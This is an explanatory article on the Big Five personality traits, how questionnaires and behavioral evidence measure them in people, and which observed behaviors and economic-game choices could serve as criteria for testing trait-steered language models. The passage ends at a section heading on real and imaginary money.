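# Human behavioral correlates of the Big Five as tests of language model personality

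## The Big Five and the idea of a behavioral criterion

The Big Five are the broad personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to Noba's *Personality Traits*, a chapter in an online psychology textbook, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert started in 1936 with almost 18,000 English dictionary words for describing people, assuming that any important difference between people will have a name. Later researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which descriptions go together, and most settled on five dimensions.

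Researchers now apply the same five traits to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and can deliberately give a model a trait. A model's answers to a personality questionnaire are easy to collect, but it is harder to establish whether the model also acts as a person with that trait would. Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with people long before chatbots existed.

### The five traits and how a questionnaire scores them

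Each trait is a scale, and most people score near the middle. "Extravert" is shorthand for someone who scores high on extraversion. People high in openness like new ideas, art and customs. Highly conscientious people are organized, hardworking and punctual. Extraverts are talkative and sociable, and prefer a loud party to a quiet evening with a book. Agreeable people are cooperative, forgiving and helpful, and would rather go along with a friend's political opinions than argue. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel negative emotions often, such as constant worry about little things. The traits are mostly independent, so you can't predict much about a person's neuroticism from their extraversion.

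Psychologists treat a tendency as a trait only if it shows up in different situations, lasts for years, and varies between people. Talkativeness meets the first condition if people who talk a lot at home also talk a lot at work. Walking on two feet fails the third because nearly everyone does it.

Researchers usually measure a person's traits with a questionnaire. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) presents one that many researchers use. It has 60 short items that complete the phrase "I am someone who...", and the respondent rates each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each trait has twelve items, divided into three sets of four, and each set measures a facet, a narrower part of the trait.

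| Trait | BFI-2 facets | A sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination | "Values art and beauty" |
| Conscientiousness | Organization, productiveness, responsibility | "Is reliable, can always be counted on" |
| Extraversion | Sociability, assertiveness, energy level | "Is dominant, acts as a leader" |
| Agreeableness | Compassion, respectfulness, trust | "Assumes the best about people" |
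| Neuroticism | Anxiety, depression, emotional volatility | "Worries a lot" |

(The BFI-2 has its own labels for two of the traits: "open-mindedness" for openness and "negative emotionality" for neuroticism.)

UC San Diego's page *Big Five Inventory-2* lists four items for organization: "Tends to be disorganized", "Is systematic, likes to keep things in order", "Keeps things neat and tidy" and "Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up". The first and last describe a disorganized person, so the scorer subtracts those two answers from 6. Answers of 2, 4, 5 and 1 therefore become 4, 4, 5 and 5, which average 4.5. Half the items on every scale are reversed like this to guard against people agreeing with whatever they read. Someone who answers 4 to all four items gets 2, 4, 4 and 2, which average 3, the midpoint.

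A score on a broad trait relates to a wide range of behavior, but a score on one of its narrow facets more accurately predicts behavior that closely matches that facet. For example, the organization facet predicts how neatly someone keeps files better than conscientiousness as a whole does.

### Four kinds of evidence about a person

A questionnaire of this sort yields self-report. In *Personality Data*, a chapter of his W. W. Norton textbook, the psychologist David Funder lists self-report with three other kinds of evidence: ratings by informants who know the person, life outcomes, and observed behavior.

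Self-report is useful because nobody else has seen a person in every situation of their life or has direct access to their intentions. It is also very cheap, and by one count 70 percent of the articles in a leading personality journal relied on it. But people describe themselves too favorably or too harshly, or withhold information. Some also fail to notice their most constant traits.

Informants, usually friends or partners, judge from hundreds of ordinary occasions, and on very desirable or very undesirable traits they can be more accurate than the person they are rating. But they see only part of that person's life, and research participants tend to nominate people who like them. Life outcomes such as grades, jobs and arrests can be checked against records, but they have many causes besides personality, such as recessions in which conscientious people also lose their jobs.

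Researchers can observe behavior in daily life or in the laboratory. In one study, participants carried an audio recorder that switched itself on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and assistants later noted who was talking, laughing or watching television. In a laboratory, the experimenter can create a situation that might never arise otherwise. For example, smoke comes in under the door, and someone outside times how long the participant takes to go for help. Observing behavior is expensive, and the meaning of the result is often unclear. W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up*, the review pages for the same chapter, gives the example of an experimenter who hands out ten unsolvable mathematics problems, times how long people keep trying, and calls the result "a real, behavioral measure of persistence". The time spent is real behavior, but it might equally reflect a wish to please the experimenter,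 or slowness to see that the problems have no solution.

Psychologists check self-reports against other kinds of evidence because each kind has different sources of error. A vain person may overrate their own sociability, but that doesn't increase the number of conversations in the audio recording. When sources with unrelated errors identify the same people as sociable, the trait itself is the most likely explanation. Psychologists also use ratings to check behavioral evidence. Long phone calls count as a sign of extraversion only because the people who make them also score as extraverts in their own ratings and their friends'.

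One hybrid, "behavioroid" data, records what people say they would do, for instance if a neighbor's house caught fire. People do not always do what they expect to do. Many tests of language models collect similar data.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

Researchers compare a trait score with any of this evidence by computing a correlation, r, which ranges from -1 to 1. An r of 0 means the two measures are unrelated. An r of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and an r of -1 means one falls exactly as the other rises.

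Conscientiousness and job performance have a correlation of .30. In *Does a correlation say anything about an individual?*, Mõttus worked out what that means for individual workers. Of 100 workers in the more conscientious half, about 60 will also be in the better-performing half, compared with 50 by chance. (For normally distributed scores, the exact share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or 59.7 percent.) A worker in the most conscientious third has a 45.7 percent chance of being in the top third for performance, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. A popular shortcut, taught in W. W. Norton's *Evaluating Assessment and Research*, adds half the correlation to 50 percent, which would give 65 percent. This works for outcomes that have only two categories, such as living and dying, but overstates the effect for continuous scores. A correlation of .30 is therefore useful for describing a group but a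 weak basis for judging one member of it.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One way to check it is to repeat the test: when 110 students took the BFI-2 again after eight weeks, Soto and John found correlations between the two occasions of .76 to .84 for the five traits. Another is to see whether the items on a scale agree with each other. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha,

α = np / [1 + p(n − 1)],

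where n is the number of items and p the average correlation between them. Four items with an average correlation of .44 give an alpha of .76, and twelve items that agree less well, at .36, still give .87. Those two alphas are the averages that the BFI-2's facet and trait scales reached in a sample of 1,000 Internet users.

The formula shows why averaging many measurements, or aggregation, helps so much. *Quality of Data*, another of Funder's chapters, published by W. W. Norton, gives an example from his schooldays. A science teacher had his classes measure the distance to another school with meter sticks. Individual pupils' results ranged from about 750 to over 1,200 meters, but the averages for three classes of 35 were 957, 959 and 956. Aggregation works the same way for measures of behavior. If a person's behavior on one occasion correlates only .20 with their behavior on another, a score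 averaged over ten such occasions has a reliability of .71.

A reliable measure can still be wrong. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and one form of it, criterion validity, is the degree to which a score predicts some outside measure. For example, Alnafisah (2026) reviewed 43 studies in *Personality, capability, and context* and found that conscientiousness was the most consistent predictor of job performance among the five traits. Noise in either the test or the outside measure lowers the correlation between them (FORRT, *Criterion validity*), so a weak correlation may mean only that the behavior was measured badly.

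Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is named after. No single correlation can establish it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains why with an invented test, X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for an investigator who only wants to predict sweating, but not for one who wants to call X a test of anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, a pattern that fits anxiety and not ambition.

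They also described an older test of attitudes toward the church. Its makers checked that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. If the two groups had scored alike, that would have cast serious doubt on the test, even though going to church is not the same as having a favorable attitude toward it.

A behavioral criterion for a trait score is a measured behavior, separate from the questionnaire, that the score ought to predict. Punctuality, for example, is an imperfect criterion for conscientiousness, because many conscientious people are sometimes late. But if people who scored high on a conscientiousness scale were no more punctual, tidy or persistent than others, there would be little reason to call it a conscientiousness scale.

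### What changes when the subject is a language model

A language model predicts what text is likely to follow the text so far. Because its training data include writing by people of every temperament, it can continue a text in the manner of almost any of them, and researchers have three main ways to make it keep to one manner. A persona prompt is an instruction in the model's input, such as "You are outgoing and talkative." It leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Activation steering alters the model's internal activity while it runs. In a common version, researchers record that activity on extraverted and on introverted text, then subtract the introverted average from the extraverted one to get a direction, v. They add a multiple of v at a chosen layer, so that the internal state h becomes h + av. A larger a strengthens the effect, and a negative a pushes toward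 introversion. Trait fine-tuning is further training on examples that display the trait. It changes the weights, so the trait should appear without a persona prompt.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of messages in the style of lively, sociable people, then gives it the BFI-2. Its extraversion score goes up because the questionnaire is also text, and a lively, sociable writer would answer "agree strongly" to an item like "Is talkative". But the model may act just as it did before when a task gives it the chance to speak first, bring in a colleague or take charge of a group.

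The standard checks on a questionnaire will not expose this, so the evidence has to come from outside the questionnaire. A model that gives the extravert's answer every time will have an excellent alpha and a near-perfect retest correlation. It will probably do well on a second extraversion questionnaire too, because the items are similar. People answer partly from memory of what they have done, but a newly fine-tuned model has no such history to draw on.

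The claims a test can support depend on what it measures. A questionnaire is enough to support the weakest claim, that the model describes itself differently.

A stronger claim is that the model writes differently, with more exclamation marks, more talk of friends and a warmer tone. This is some evidence of personality, since word use is a recognized clue to personality in people. But fine-tuning on extraverted text teaches exactly this style, so the change is not surprising. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence about AI agents into Funder's four kinds and separates the language an agent uses from the actions it takes at each step.

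The third and strongest claim is that adding a trait changes the model's choices across situations. A customer service model with added agreeableness may rate itself as forgiving and apologize more warmly, yet turn down the same late refund requests as before. Only the refund decisions test this claim, and one kind of decision is not enough. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel unsettled the field by arguing that people are much less consistent than trait theory implies. A child who cheats on school tests, for example, may keep strictly to the rules of a game. Similarly, a model that has become generous with refunds may have changed only in how it handles refunds. Before calling it agreeable, a researcher would want to see it also concede more in a negotiation and share more when dividing a sum of money.

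Intuition is an unreliable guide to which behaviors belong on such a list. In a study in which observers rated college students' bedrooms, more conscientious students tended to have tidier rooms and more open students tended to have a wider variety of books and magazines, but the rooms of extraverts and introverts looked about the same.

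## What people high in each trait are observed to do

To learn what people with a given trait do, someone has to count their acts. *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) provides a theoretical basis for this by treating a trait as a summary of how often a person performs certain acts. On this view, calling someone sociable means reporting that they have done many sociable things, without explaining why they did them. Some acts are better examples of a trait than others. Phoning a friend just to chat is a central example of sociability, while nodding to a neighbor is a marginal one, and there is no sharp line between sociable acts and other acts.

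### How researchers count acts

Funder and Sneed (1993), in *Behavioral Manifestations of Personality*, filmed 140 undergraduates in two social interactions, and coders scored each tape for 62 behaviors. People who knew the students well described their personalities, and other participants judged how good a clue each behavior was to each Big Five trait. These judgments closely matched the behaviors' actual correlations with the acquaintances' descriptions. So people's common sense about behavior in conversation is more reliable than the bedroom study might suggest.

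*Predicting Actual Behavior From the Explicit and Implicit Self-Concept of Personality* (Back, Schmukle and Egloff, 2009) measured more than 50 behaviors in 130 people across several social situations. The researchers used theory and experts' ratings to assign the behaviors to the five traits in advance, so they could not pick whichever correlations came out well. Questionnaire scores predicted behavior for all five traits.

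A film of this kind covers a short time in a setting the researcher has chosen, whereas the audio recorder mentioned earlier, the Electronically Activated Recorder, records people during ordinary days. The largest study using it, *‘Personality in Its Natural Habitat’ Revisited* (Tackman, Baranski and colleagues, 2020), pooled 462 adults from four earlier projects: a meditation trial in Atlanta, and studies in Tucson of breast cancer patients' partners, recently separated people and healthy older adults. Participants wore the device for two to six days. It saved 30 or 50 seconds of sound every 9 to 12 minutes, or 5 to 10 percent of their waking hours, and they never knew when it was on. Research assistants coded each clip and typed out the wearer's words so that software could count them. A person's score for laughing is the percentage of their clips that contain laughter.

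Tackman and colleagues tested 620 correlations between traits and behaviors, enough that some would look significant by chance. To estimate how many, they shuffled the trait scores among the participants 10,000 times and recalculated the correlations. The shuffled scores produced about six significant correlations per trait. The real scores produced 51 for neuroticism, 36 for extraversion, 28 for conscientiousness, 26 for openness and 22 for agreeableness. The links as a group are therefore not due to chance, though any single one might be.

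The correlations are also small. For men and women together, the significant ones averaged between .11 and .16, depending on the trait, and only one exceeded .30. By the formula in the previous section, a correlation of .13 means that of 100 people in the higher half on a trait, about 54 are also in the higher half for the behavior.

In experience sampling, people log their own behavior several times a day. For a study of personal values, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes (*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*). The short interval leaves participants little to remember. Personality researchers use a version in which people rate, for example, how talkative or organized they have just been.

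In 2009 William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher pooled fifteen experience-sampling studies. They found that a person's average over many self-reports correlated between .42 and .56 with the questionnaire score for the same trait. These correlations are three or four times the usual ones from the recorder, but the two are not directly comparable. The averages cover the whole trait and are more reliable because they combine many occasions, whereas the recorder correlations are for single behaviors such as sighing. In experience sampling, the same person also supplies both the reports and the questionnaire answers, so a mistaken self-image would affect both.

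The easiest method is to ask people once about a whole year. Chapman and Goldberg (2017), in *Act-Frequency Signatures of the Big Five*, gave a community sample a list of 400 everyday acts and asked how often they had done each in the past year. The list was meant to cover as much of daily life as possible, regardless of trait. After a statistical correction to limit the share of false positives, they found 26 acts typical of openness (which they call Intellect), 24 of extraversion, 13 of emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), nine of conscientiousness and six of agreeableness.

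Skimina and colleagues describe a similar analysis by Elleman and colleagues, who picked the ten acts out of 200 that were most strongly related to each trait. The average correlation ranged from .18 for emotional stability to .36 for extraversion. These averages are somewhat higher than they would be in a new sample, because the acts were chosen for their strong correlations in this one. In a conference poster, *Behaviors predict outcomes better than the Big Five*, Elleman, Condon and Revelle then built Big Five scales entirely from behaviors and compared them with traditional scales on four outcomes.

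### Extraversion

Extraverts talk more. In the recorder study, extraversion correlated most strongly with the number of words a person spoke (.28), and it also correlated with the share of clips in which they were talking (.20). Extraverts also expressed affection more (.22), spent more time on the phone (.16) and in entertaining social activities (.15), and laughed more (.14).

Some of this is because extraverts talk in more of their clips, which gives them more chances to say something affectionate or to laugh. But Tackman and colleagues scored gossip as a share of the time a person spent talking. It still correlated .19 with extraversion, so extraverts gossip more even after allowing for how much they talk.

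Extraverts expressed more anger and frustration (.16), which fits less well with the stereotype of the cheerful extravert. The link between extraversion and laughter is less certain than most people would guess, because the first recorder study, which followed 96 college students in 2006, did not find it. That study did find that extraverts spent less time alone.

Some extraverts also behave quite differently from others. Tackman and colleagues split each trait into two facets and found 64 cases in which the facets had different correlations with a behavior. Of these, 34 were within extraversion, and nearly all of those involved language. For example, assertive people used more words about the present, and energetic people used fewer. A score for the broad trait averages these tendencies, which can cancel out.

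Talkativeness in childhood predicted adult behavior in a study by Christopher Nave and colleagues, described in Medical Xpress' *Childhood Personality Traits Predict Adult Behavior* (2010). Teachers in Hawaii rated the personalities of about 2,400 elementary school children in the 1960s, and the study compared those ratings with how 144 of the children behaved in interviews filmed forty years later. The teachers did not use the Big Five, but one of their ratings, "verbally fluent", meant unrestrained talkativeness. Children who scored high on it became adults who spoke fluently, tried to control the situation and showed interest in intellectual matters. Those who scored low were more likely to seek advice, give up when faced with obstacles and come across as awkward. Children rated as impulsive became loud, talkative adults with a wide range of interests.

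Teachers who saw the children every day rated them decades before anyone coded the films, so a flattering self-image can't explain why the ratings matched the filmed behavior. Intelligence might explain part of the match. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, teachers' ratings of personality overlapped with measures of the pupils' intelligence, probably because bright children handle social situations better. The talkative Hawaiian children also seemed more intelligent on film as adults, so their teachers may have been rating a mixture of personality and intelligence.

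### Conscientiousness

In the audio recordings, conscientiousness showed up mostly as restraint. Conscientious people blamed others less (-.19), swore less (-.17), complained less (-.13), spent less time intoxicated (-.15) and used fewer words for negative emotions (-.18). Staying sober and not swearing are the closest these data come to rule-keeping, and using more words about work (.13) is the closest they come to hard work. An audio recorder can't detect punctuality or tidiness, the textbook signs of a conscientious person. The evidence for tidiness comes from places such as the bedrooms described earlier.

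Conscientious people also showed restraint in things most people would count as pleasant. They sang less (-.19), expressed less affection (-.13) and told others less about their feelings (-.14). They spent less time with friends and acquaintances (-.17) and received less support from other people (-.18). Tackman and colleagues suggest that conscientious people rely less on others.

Two of the strongest correlations have no obvious connection with the trait. Conscientious people spent more time eating and drinking (.22) and less time traveling from place to place (-.21). Age may be part of the reason. The average age in the four samples ranged from 34 to 76, and the researchers calculated each correlation across all participants without adjusting for sample. If older people are more conscientious and also travel less, conscientiousness will correlate with less travel even if it has no influence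 on it. The researchers chose this method because they wanted links that hold across a broad population, but it makes the odder results hard to interpret.

Which behaviors indicate a trait also depends on a person's circumstances. In the 2006 sample of students, more conscientious people had more of their conversations in class but spent less time at work. A paid job takes time away from a student's studying. Among employees, a researcher would expect more conscientious people to spend more time at work.

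The two facets differed here too. Orderly people used more words for certainty, quantity and space, while self-disciplined people talked more about work. Orderly people also spent less time outdoors (-.15), but self-discipline was almost unrelated to time outdoors (.02).

### Agreeableness

Agreeableness had the fewest correlates of any trait in the recorder study and the fewest typical acts in Chapman and Goldberg's inventory. Most of the links found make sense. Agreeable people expressed gratitude more often (.13), said "we" more (.12) and used more words of agreement such as "yes" (.10). They swore less (-.11) and used fewer angry words (-.10). They also talked more about spirituality (.12) and spent slightly more time in church activities (.09).

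However, agreeableness correlated most strongly with spending less time outdoors (-.17), followed by using more conjunctions (.16), and Tackman and colleagues could not explain either. Its correlation with expressing affection was .16 for men and -.10 for women, and neither figure was clearly different from zero, even though affection sounds central to the trait. Extraverts and neurotic people did express more affection.

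The pooled data gave little support to the early recorder study's suggestion that men and women often show the same trait in different ways. Only 31 of the 620 comparisons (5 percent) differed by sex, about what chance would produce. But 15 of those 31 concerned agreeableness, so men and women may express this trait differently. For example, agreeableness correlated with expressing gratitude among men (.26) but not among women (.02).

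The Hawaiian ratings included modesty, which some questionnaires count as part of agreeableness. As adults, the children rated as humble were more likely to express guilt and insecurity, ask for reassurance and say negative things about themselves, but they did not stand out as especially kind. Children rated low in modesty grew up to speak loudly and behave condescendingly.

The results may be weak partly because ordinary days contain few real conflicts. Most people are polite most of the time, and agreeable people stand out only when others would lose patience or keep the larger share for themselves. Researchers can set up such moments in laboratory games, but recordings of daily life capture them only when they happen to occur.

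### Neuroticism

Neuroticism was the easiest trait to observe in the recorder study, with 51 correlates, even though worry is a private experience. It also had the largest correlation for men and women together, which was with blaming other people (.31). Neurotic people expressed more anger and frustration (.23), complained more (.17) and swore more (.22). They also used more negative emotion words (.23), including words for anxiety (.16).

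People high in neuroticism spent more time talking (.19) and more time with friends and acquaintances (.19), and they expressed more affection (.27), contrary to the stereotype that they are quiet and withdrawn. Differences between the facets explain part of this. People who scored high on the depression facet spoke somewhat fewer words (-.10) and said "we" less often (-.15), while anxious people did neither. A test that treats silence as a sign of neuroticism would miss people who are anxious but talkative.

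Neurotic people also spent more time intoxicated (.20), and this link was much stronger in men (.35) than in women (.11). Like conscientiousness, neuroticism had a puzzling correlation with travel, but a positive one (.26). Differences between the samples could have affected some of these figures. One of the four samples included only people going through a separation, who have unusual reasons to be both distressed and angry at someone.

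In the inventories of acts, by contrast, even the ten best acts for emotional stability had an average correlation of only .18, the lowest of any trait. The clearest example from Chapman and Goldberg's list is that emotionally stable people take fewer tranquilizers. The correlations are probably weaker because inventories cover activities, such as reading, going to parties or taking pills, while neuroticism affects the tone of ordinary conversation. Two people who each have dinner with a friend once a week would give the same answer on an inventory, even if only one of them spends the evening complaining.

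Neurotic people spent less time with strangers (-.10), and people usually complain to those they know. Neurotic people therefore have less opportunity to show the trait when filmed in a laboratory with an unfamiliar partner than when they wear a recorder at home.

### Openness

In Chapman and Goldberg's inventory, openness had more typical acts than any other trait. Besides the expected cultural and intellectual pursuits, these included lounging around the house without clothes on, which Skimina and colleagues say surprised the researchers.

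In the recordings, by contrast, the most reliable correlates of openness were all in word choice rather than other behavior. Open people used fewer common verbs (-.22), fewer words about the present (-.19), fewer negations such as "not" (-.17), fewer personal pronouns (-.16) and more articles, "a" and "the" (.13). This pattern fits someone who talks more about things and ideas than about what people are doing at the moment. Open people also yawned less, but this correlation was weaker (-.11).

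The difference between the two methods is not surprising, because reading a novel or looking at a painting is almost silent and gives a recorder nothing to pick up. The books and magazines in the bedrooms did give evidence of reading. To observe openness, a researcher needs to know what people choose to read, watch or make.

### Words as evidence, and how well the early findings held up

The word counts in these studies come from a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC. Its 2015 version has a dictionary of almost 6,400 words and word stems sorted into categories, such as anger words or words about family. The program calculates what percentage of a person's words fall into each category. It counts words without regard to context, so the "angry" in "I'm not angry" counts as an anger word.

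*The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (2022) is the first meta-analysis of these word counts. It pools the results of earlier studies, covering 52 word categories and 85,724 people in 31 samples, including the recorder study's participants. The language analyzed ranges from everyday conversation to social media posts and student assignments. The table compares the meta-analysis with the recorder study for the categories that appear in both. The pooled correlations are corrected for the unreliability of the personality questionnaires, which makes them slightly larger than the raw correlations.

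| Trait | Word category | Recorder study (462 people) | Pooled samples (about 84,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Total words | .28 | .03 |
| Extraversion | Social words | .16 | .08 |
| Extraversion | "I" words | .14 | .01 |
| Conscientiousness | Negative emotion | -.18 | -.12 |
| Conscientiousness | Swearing | -.17 | -.11 |
| Conscientiousness | Work | .13 | .08 |
| Agreeableness | Anger | -.10 | -.14 |
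| Agreeableness | Swearing | -.11 | -.10 |
| Agreeableness | "We" words | .12 | .07 |
| Neuroticism | Negative emotion | .23 | .12 |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety | .16 | .09 |
| Neuroticism | Swearing | .22 | .05 |
| Openness | Articles | .13 | .09 |
| Openness | Present-focused words | -.19 | -.07 |
| Openness | Negations | -.17 | -.04 |

The directions all agree, but most of the correlations shrink, many by half or more. The exceptions are in agreeableness, where the correlations with avoiding anger words and swearing do not shrink. The link between extraversion and the number of words almost vanishes, probably because many of the pooled samples consist of writing, and talkative people have little chance to write more when the instructions set the length. One study, for instance, asked people for 100 to 200 words about an election.

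Tackman and colleagues also cite an early study of a month of tweets, which linked long words to extraversion, "I" to neuroticism and work words to conscientiousness. In the pooled figures published with *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, "I" has a correlation of .10 with neuroticism and work words .08 with conscientiousness, but long words have almost no correlation with extraversion (-.02). Long words are the strongest single correlate of openness, at .11.

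Even the strongest category for each trait correlated only weakly with people's self-reports, at between .08 and .14, and all 52 categories together explained an average of 5.1 percent of the differences between people. When observers rated the personalities instead, the strongest correlations were between .18 and .39, and the 52 categories explained 38.5 percent of the differences.

One explanation is that observers rely heavily on wording, even when it reveals little about how people see themselves. They rated people who used many tentative words, such as "maybe", as more open (.16), and people who swore as less open (-.16). Neither habit was meaningfully correlated with self-rated openness (.01 and .02). Only 20 of the 260 combinations of trait and category showed correlations with both self-reports and observers' ratings. A text can therefore seem typical of a trait without being good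 evidence that the writer has it. Longer texts gave stronger correlations, as one would expect from aggregation.

### Which traits are visible, and to whom

Extraversion is the easiest trait to see by almost any method because it is audible, involves other people and shows within minutes. Neuroticism can be just as visible, but mainly to friends and family, and it is largely undetectable from a list of a person's activities. In everyday talk, people high in conscientiousness or agreeableness stand out mainly for what they don't do, such as swear or blame others, and it takes many hours of observation to establish that a behavior is rare. Openness shows in people's phrasing and choice of activities, but not in how they spend time with others.

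The setting can change this order. When researchers filmed members of the Hawaiian group taking a test of cognitive ability, self-rated extraversion, conscientiousness and openness each had a significant number of behavioral correlates. Unlike small talk, a hard intellectual task lets people show interest or persistence.

Evidence from inventories and daily logs also needs separate treatment, because it records what people say they did, not what anyone observed. *Sensing Sociability in Daily Life*, a study that used smartphones to measure social behavior, opens by asking readers how many conversations they have in a day and how long these last. Most people find such questions hard to answer, and someone who cannot remember may reason that they are sociable and so must have quite a few. The number they report will then agree with their extraversion score even if the real number would not.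 The correlations of .18 to .36 from inventories and .42 to .56 from daily reports are therefore mainly evidence that people describe themselves consistently, and the smaller correlations from recordings are better evidence of what they do.

The final table lists the behaviors with the best support for each trait. A minus sign means that people high in the trait do less of that behavior.

| Trait | Best-supported behaviors | Typical correlation | Method |
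|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Speaks more words, spends more time talking and on the phone, expresses more affection | .16 to .28 | Sound recorder |
| Extraversion | Ten most closely related everyday acts, such as planning a party | .36 on average | Self-reported acts |
| Conscientiousness | Blames others, swears, complains and gets drunk less | -.13 to -.19 | Sound recorder |
| Agreeableness | Expresses more gratitude | .13 | Sound recorder |
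| Agreeableness | Uses fewer anger words and swear words | -.10 to -.14 | Word counts, pooled samples |
| Neuroticism | Blames others, expresses anger and complains more | .17 to .31 | Sound recorder |
| Neuroticism | Uses more negative emotion words, "I" and anxiety words | .09 to .12 | Word counts, pooled samples |
| Openness | Uses more long words and articles | .09 to .11 | Word counts, pooled samples |
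| Openness | Ten most closely related everyday acts | Between .18 and .36 on average | Self-reported acts |

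## Games, laboratory tasks and the size of the human correlations

Economic games create conflicts of interest that are rare in daily life. A researcher gives people some money and a few rules, then records what they do. These games are easy to adapt for a language model because the rules fit into a paragraph and the answer is a number or a single word.

### The rules of the games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. *Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025) uses the game to test a language model and describes a version in which the player divides $100 with a coworker.

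*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the ultimatum game in which a proposer offers part of $10 to a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A proposer may therefore make a large offer out of generosity or only to avoid a refusal, and a responder who refuses $1 gives up that dollar to punish a stingy proposer.

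In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, usually without knowing the other's choice. *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation* (Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia, 2026) used the payoffs in the table with students in Verona.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | €15 each | You get nothing, the other gets €19 |
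| You defect | You get €19, the other gets nothing | €6 each |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (€19 instead of €15 if the other cooperates, €6 instead of nothing if the other defects). But if both players defect, they get €6 each, when they could have had €15 each by cooperating.

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020), the largest review of personality in these games, covers three more. In the trust game, a trustor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. In a public goods game, members of a group pay into a shared account, the experimenter multiplies the total, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing. Suppose four players have €10 each and the experimenter doubles the account. If all four pay in everything, each ends up with €20. If one pays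 in nothing, that player ends up with €25 and the others with €15. In a commons dilemma, players instead take from a shared stock that partly grows back after each round.

People are fairly consistent in these games. Thielmann and colleagues put the correlation between two plays of the same game at about .70 to .80, and between different games at about .40. So people differ in stable ways that a personality questionnaire could predict.

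### Which traits predict sharing and cooperation

In an earlier review, *The Role of Interpersonal Traits in Social Decision Making*, Zhao and Smillie (2015) concluded that agreeable people cooperate more and share more equally in several games. The results for extraversion were unclear. Zhao and Smillie suggest that extraversion combines a drive to get things for oneself with a wish to be close to others, and that these motives conflict when there is money to divide.

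Two meta-analyses have since quantified this. The smaller one, *Personality and prosocial behavior*, analyzes nearly 2,500 individual observations from 15 experiments. Agreeableness and openness predicted prosocial behavior (acts that benefit others, often at a cost to oneself), and the other three traits did not.

Thielmann and colleagues pooled 770 studies with 152,077 participants and reached the same conclusion. Across all the games, prosocial behavior had a correlation of .12 with agreeableness and .07 with openness. Its correlations with conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism were within .01 of zero. More than half of the pooled results were previously unpublished, which limits the effect of journals' preference for positive findings. These correlations are corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires; without the correction, the correlation with agreeableness is .10.

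Some traits outside the Big Five correlate more strongly with behavior in the games. Honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed in the rival six-trait HEXACO model, correlated at .20. Social value orientation, a preference for how to divide resources between oneself and others, correlated at .26, but researchers usually measure it with hypothetical choices much like the games.

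The averages hide differences between games:

| Game and role | Agreeableness | Honesty-humility | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | .16 | .26 | .00 |
| Trust game, trustee | .13 | .22 | .00 |
| Trust game, trustor | .09 | .11 | -.05 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | .08 | .09 | .02 |
| Ultimatum game, responder | .07 | .02 | .02 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, public goods and commons games | .07 | .18 | -.01 |

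Thielmann and colleagues explain this pattern by what each game allows a player to do. Personality has more influence when the rules leave people free to do as they like. Dictators and trustees can exploit someone who can't retaliate, and honesty-humility matters most in those roles. Responders in the ultimatum game can't exploit anyone, and the correlation almost disappears. Proposers can be selfish, but the responder may refuse their offer, so even a greedy proposer has a reason to make a decent one.

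The payoffs matter too. For a prisoner's dilemma, researchers summarize them as

K = (R − P) / (T − S),

where R is the payoff when both players cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. In the Verona game, K is (15 − 6) / (19 − 0), or .47. A low K means a strong temptation to defect. Agreeableness predicted cooperation better in games with a low K, presumably because nearly everyone cooperates when it costs them little.

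Even in the dictator game, it is unclear which part of agreeableness predicts giving. Some questionnaires divide the trait into politeness, which includes respect for rules and other people's claims, and compassion, which is emotional concern for others. *Individual differences in good manners rather than compassion predict fair allocations* argues that dictators who share equally are following a fairness norm, and that their giving is weak evidence of compassion for the other player. A related paper, *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, also examines what people do when they can punish someone who has been unfair or help the victim. Earlier research found that people who punish in one game tend to punish in others, but that this tendency is unrelated to how cooperative they are. A model that readily punishes unfair players is therefore not necessarily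 disagreeable.

Removing the cost of giving is one way to separate the motives. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) reports two studies that did this, with 560 participants. The studies used a "generosity game", in which the player's own payment is fixed and the only decision is how much the partner gets. Someone who gives little in the dictator game but a lot in this one wants to keep their money and is not hostile to the partner.

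The correlation between agreeableness and prosocial behavior also depends on the questionnaire. It was .21 for the Big Five Aspects Scale, which scores politeness and compassion separately, and ranged from .08 to .12 for other questionnaires. A researcher who compares a model with humans should therefore use the human correlation for the same questionnaire.

### Real and imaginary money

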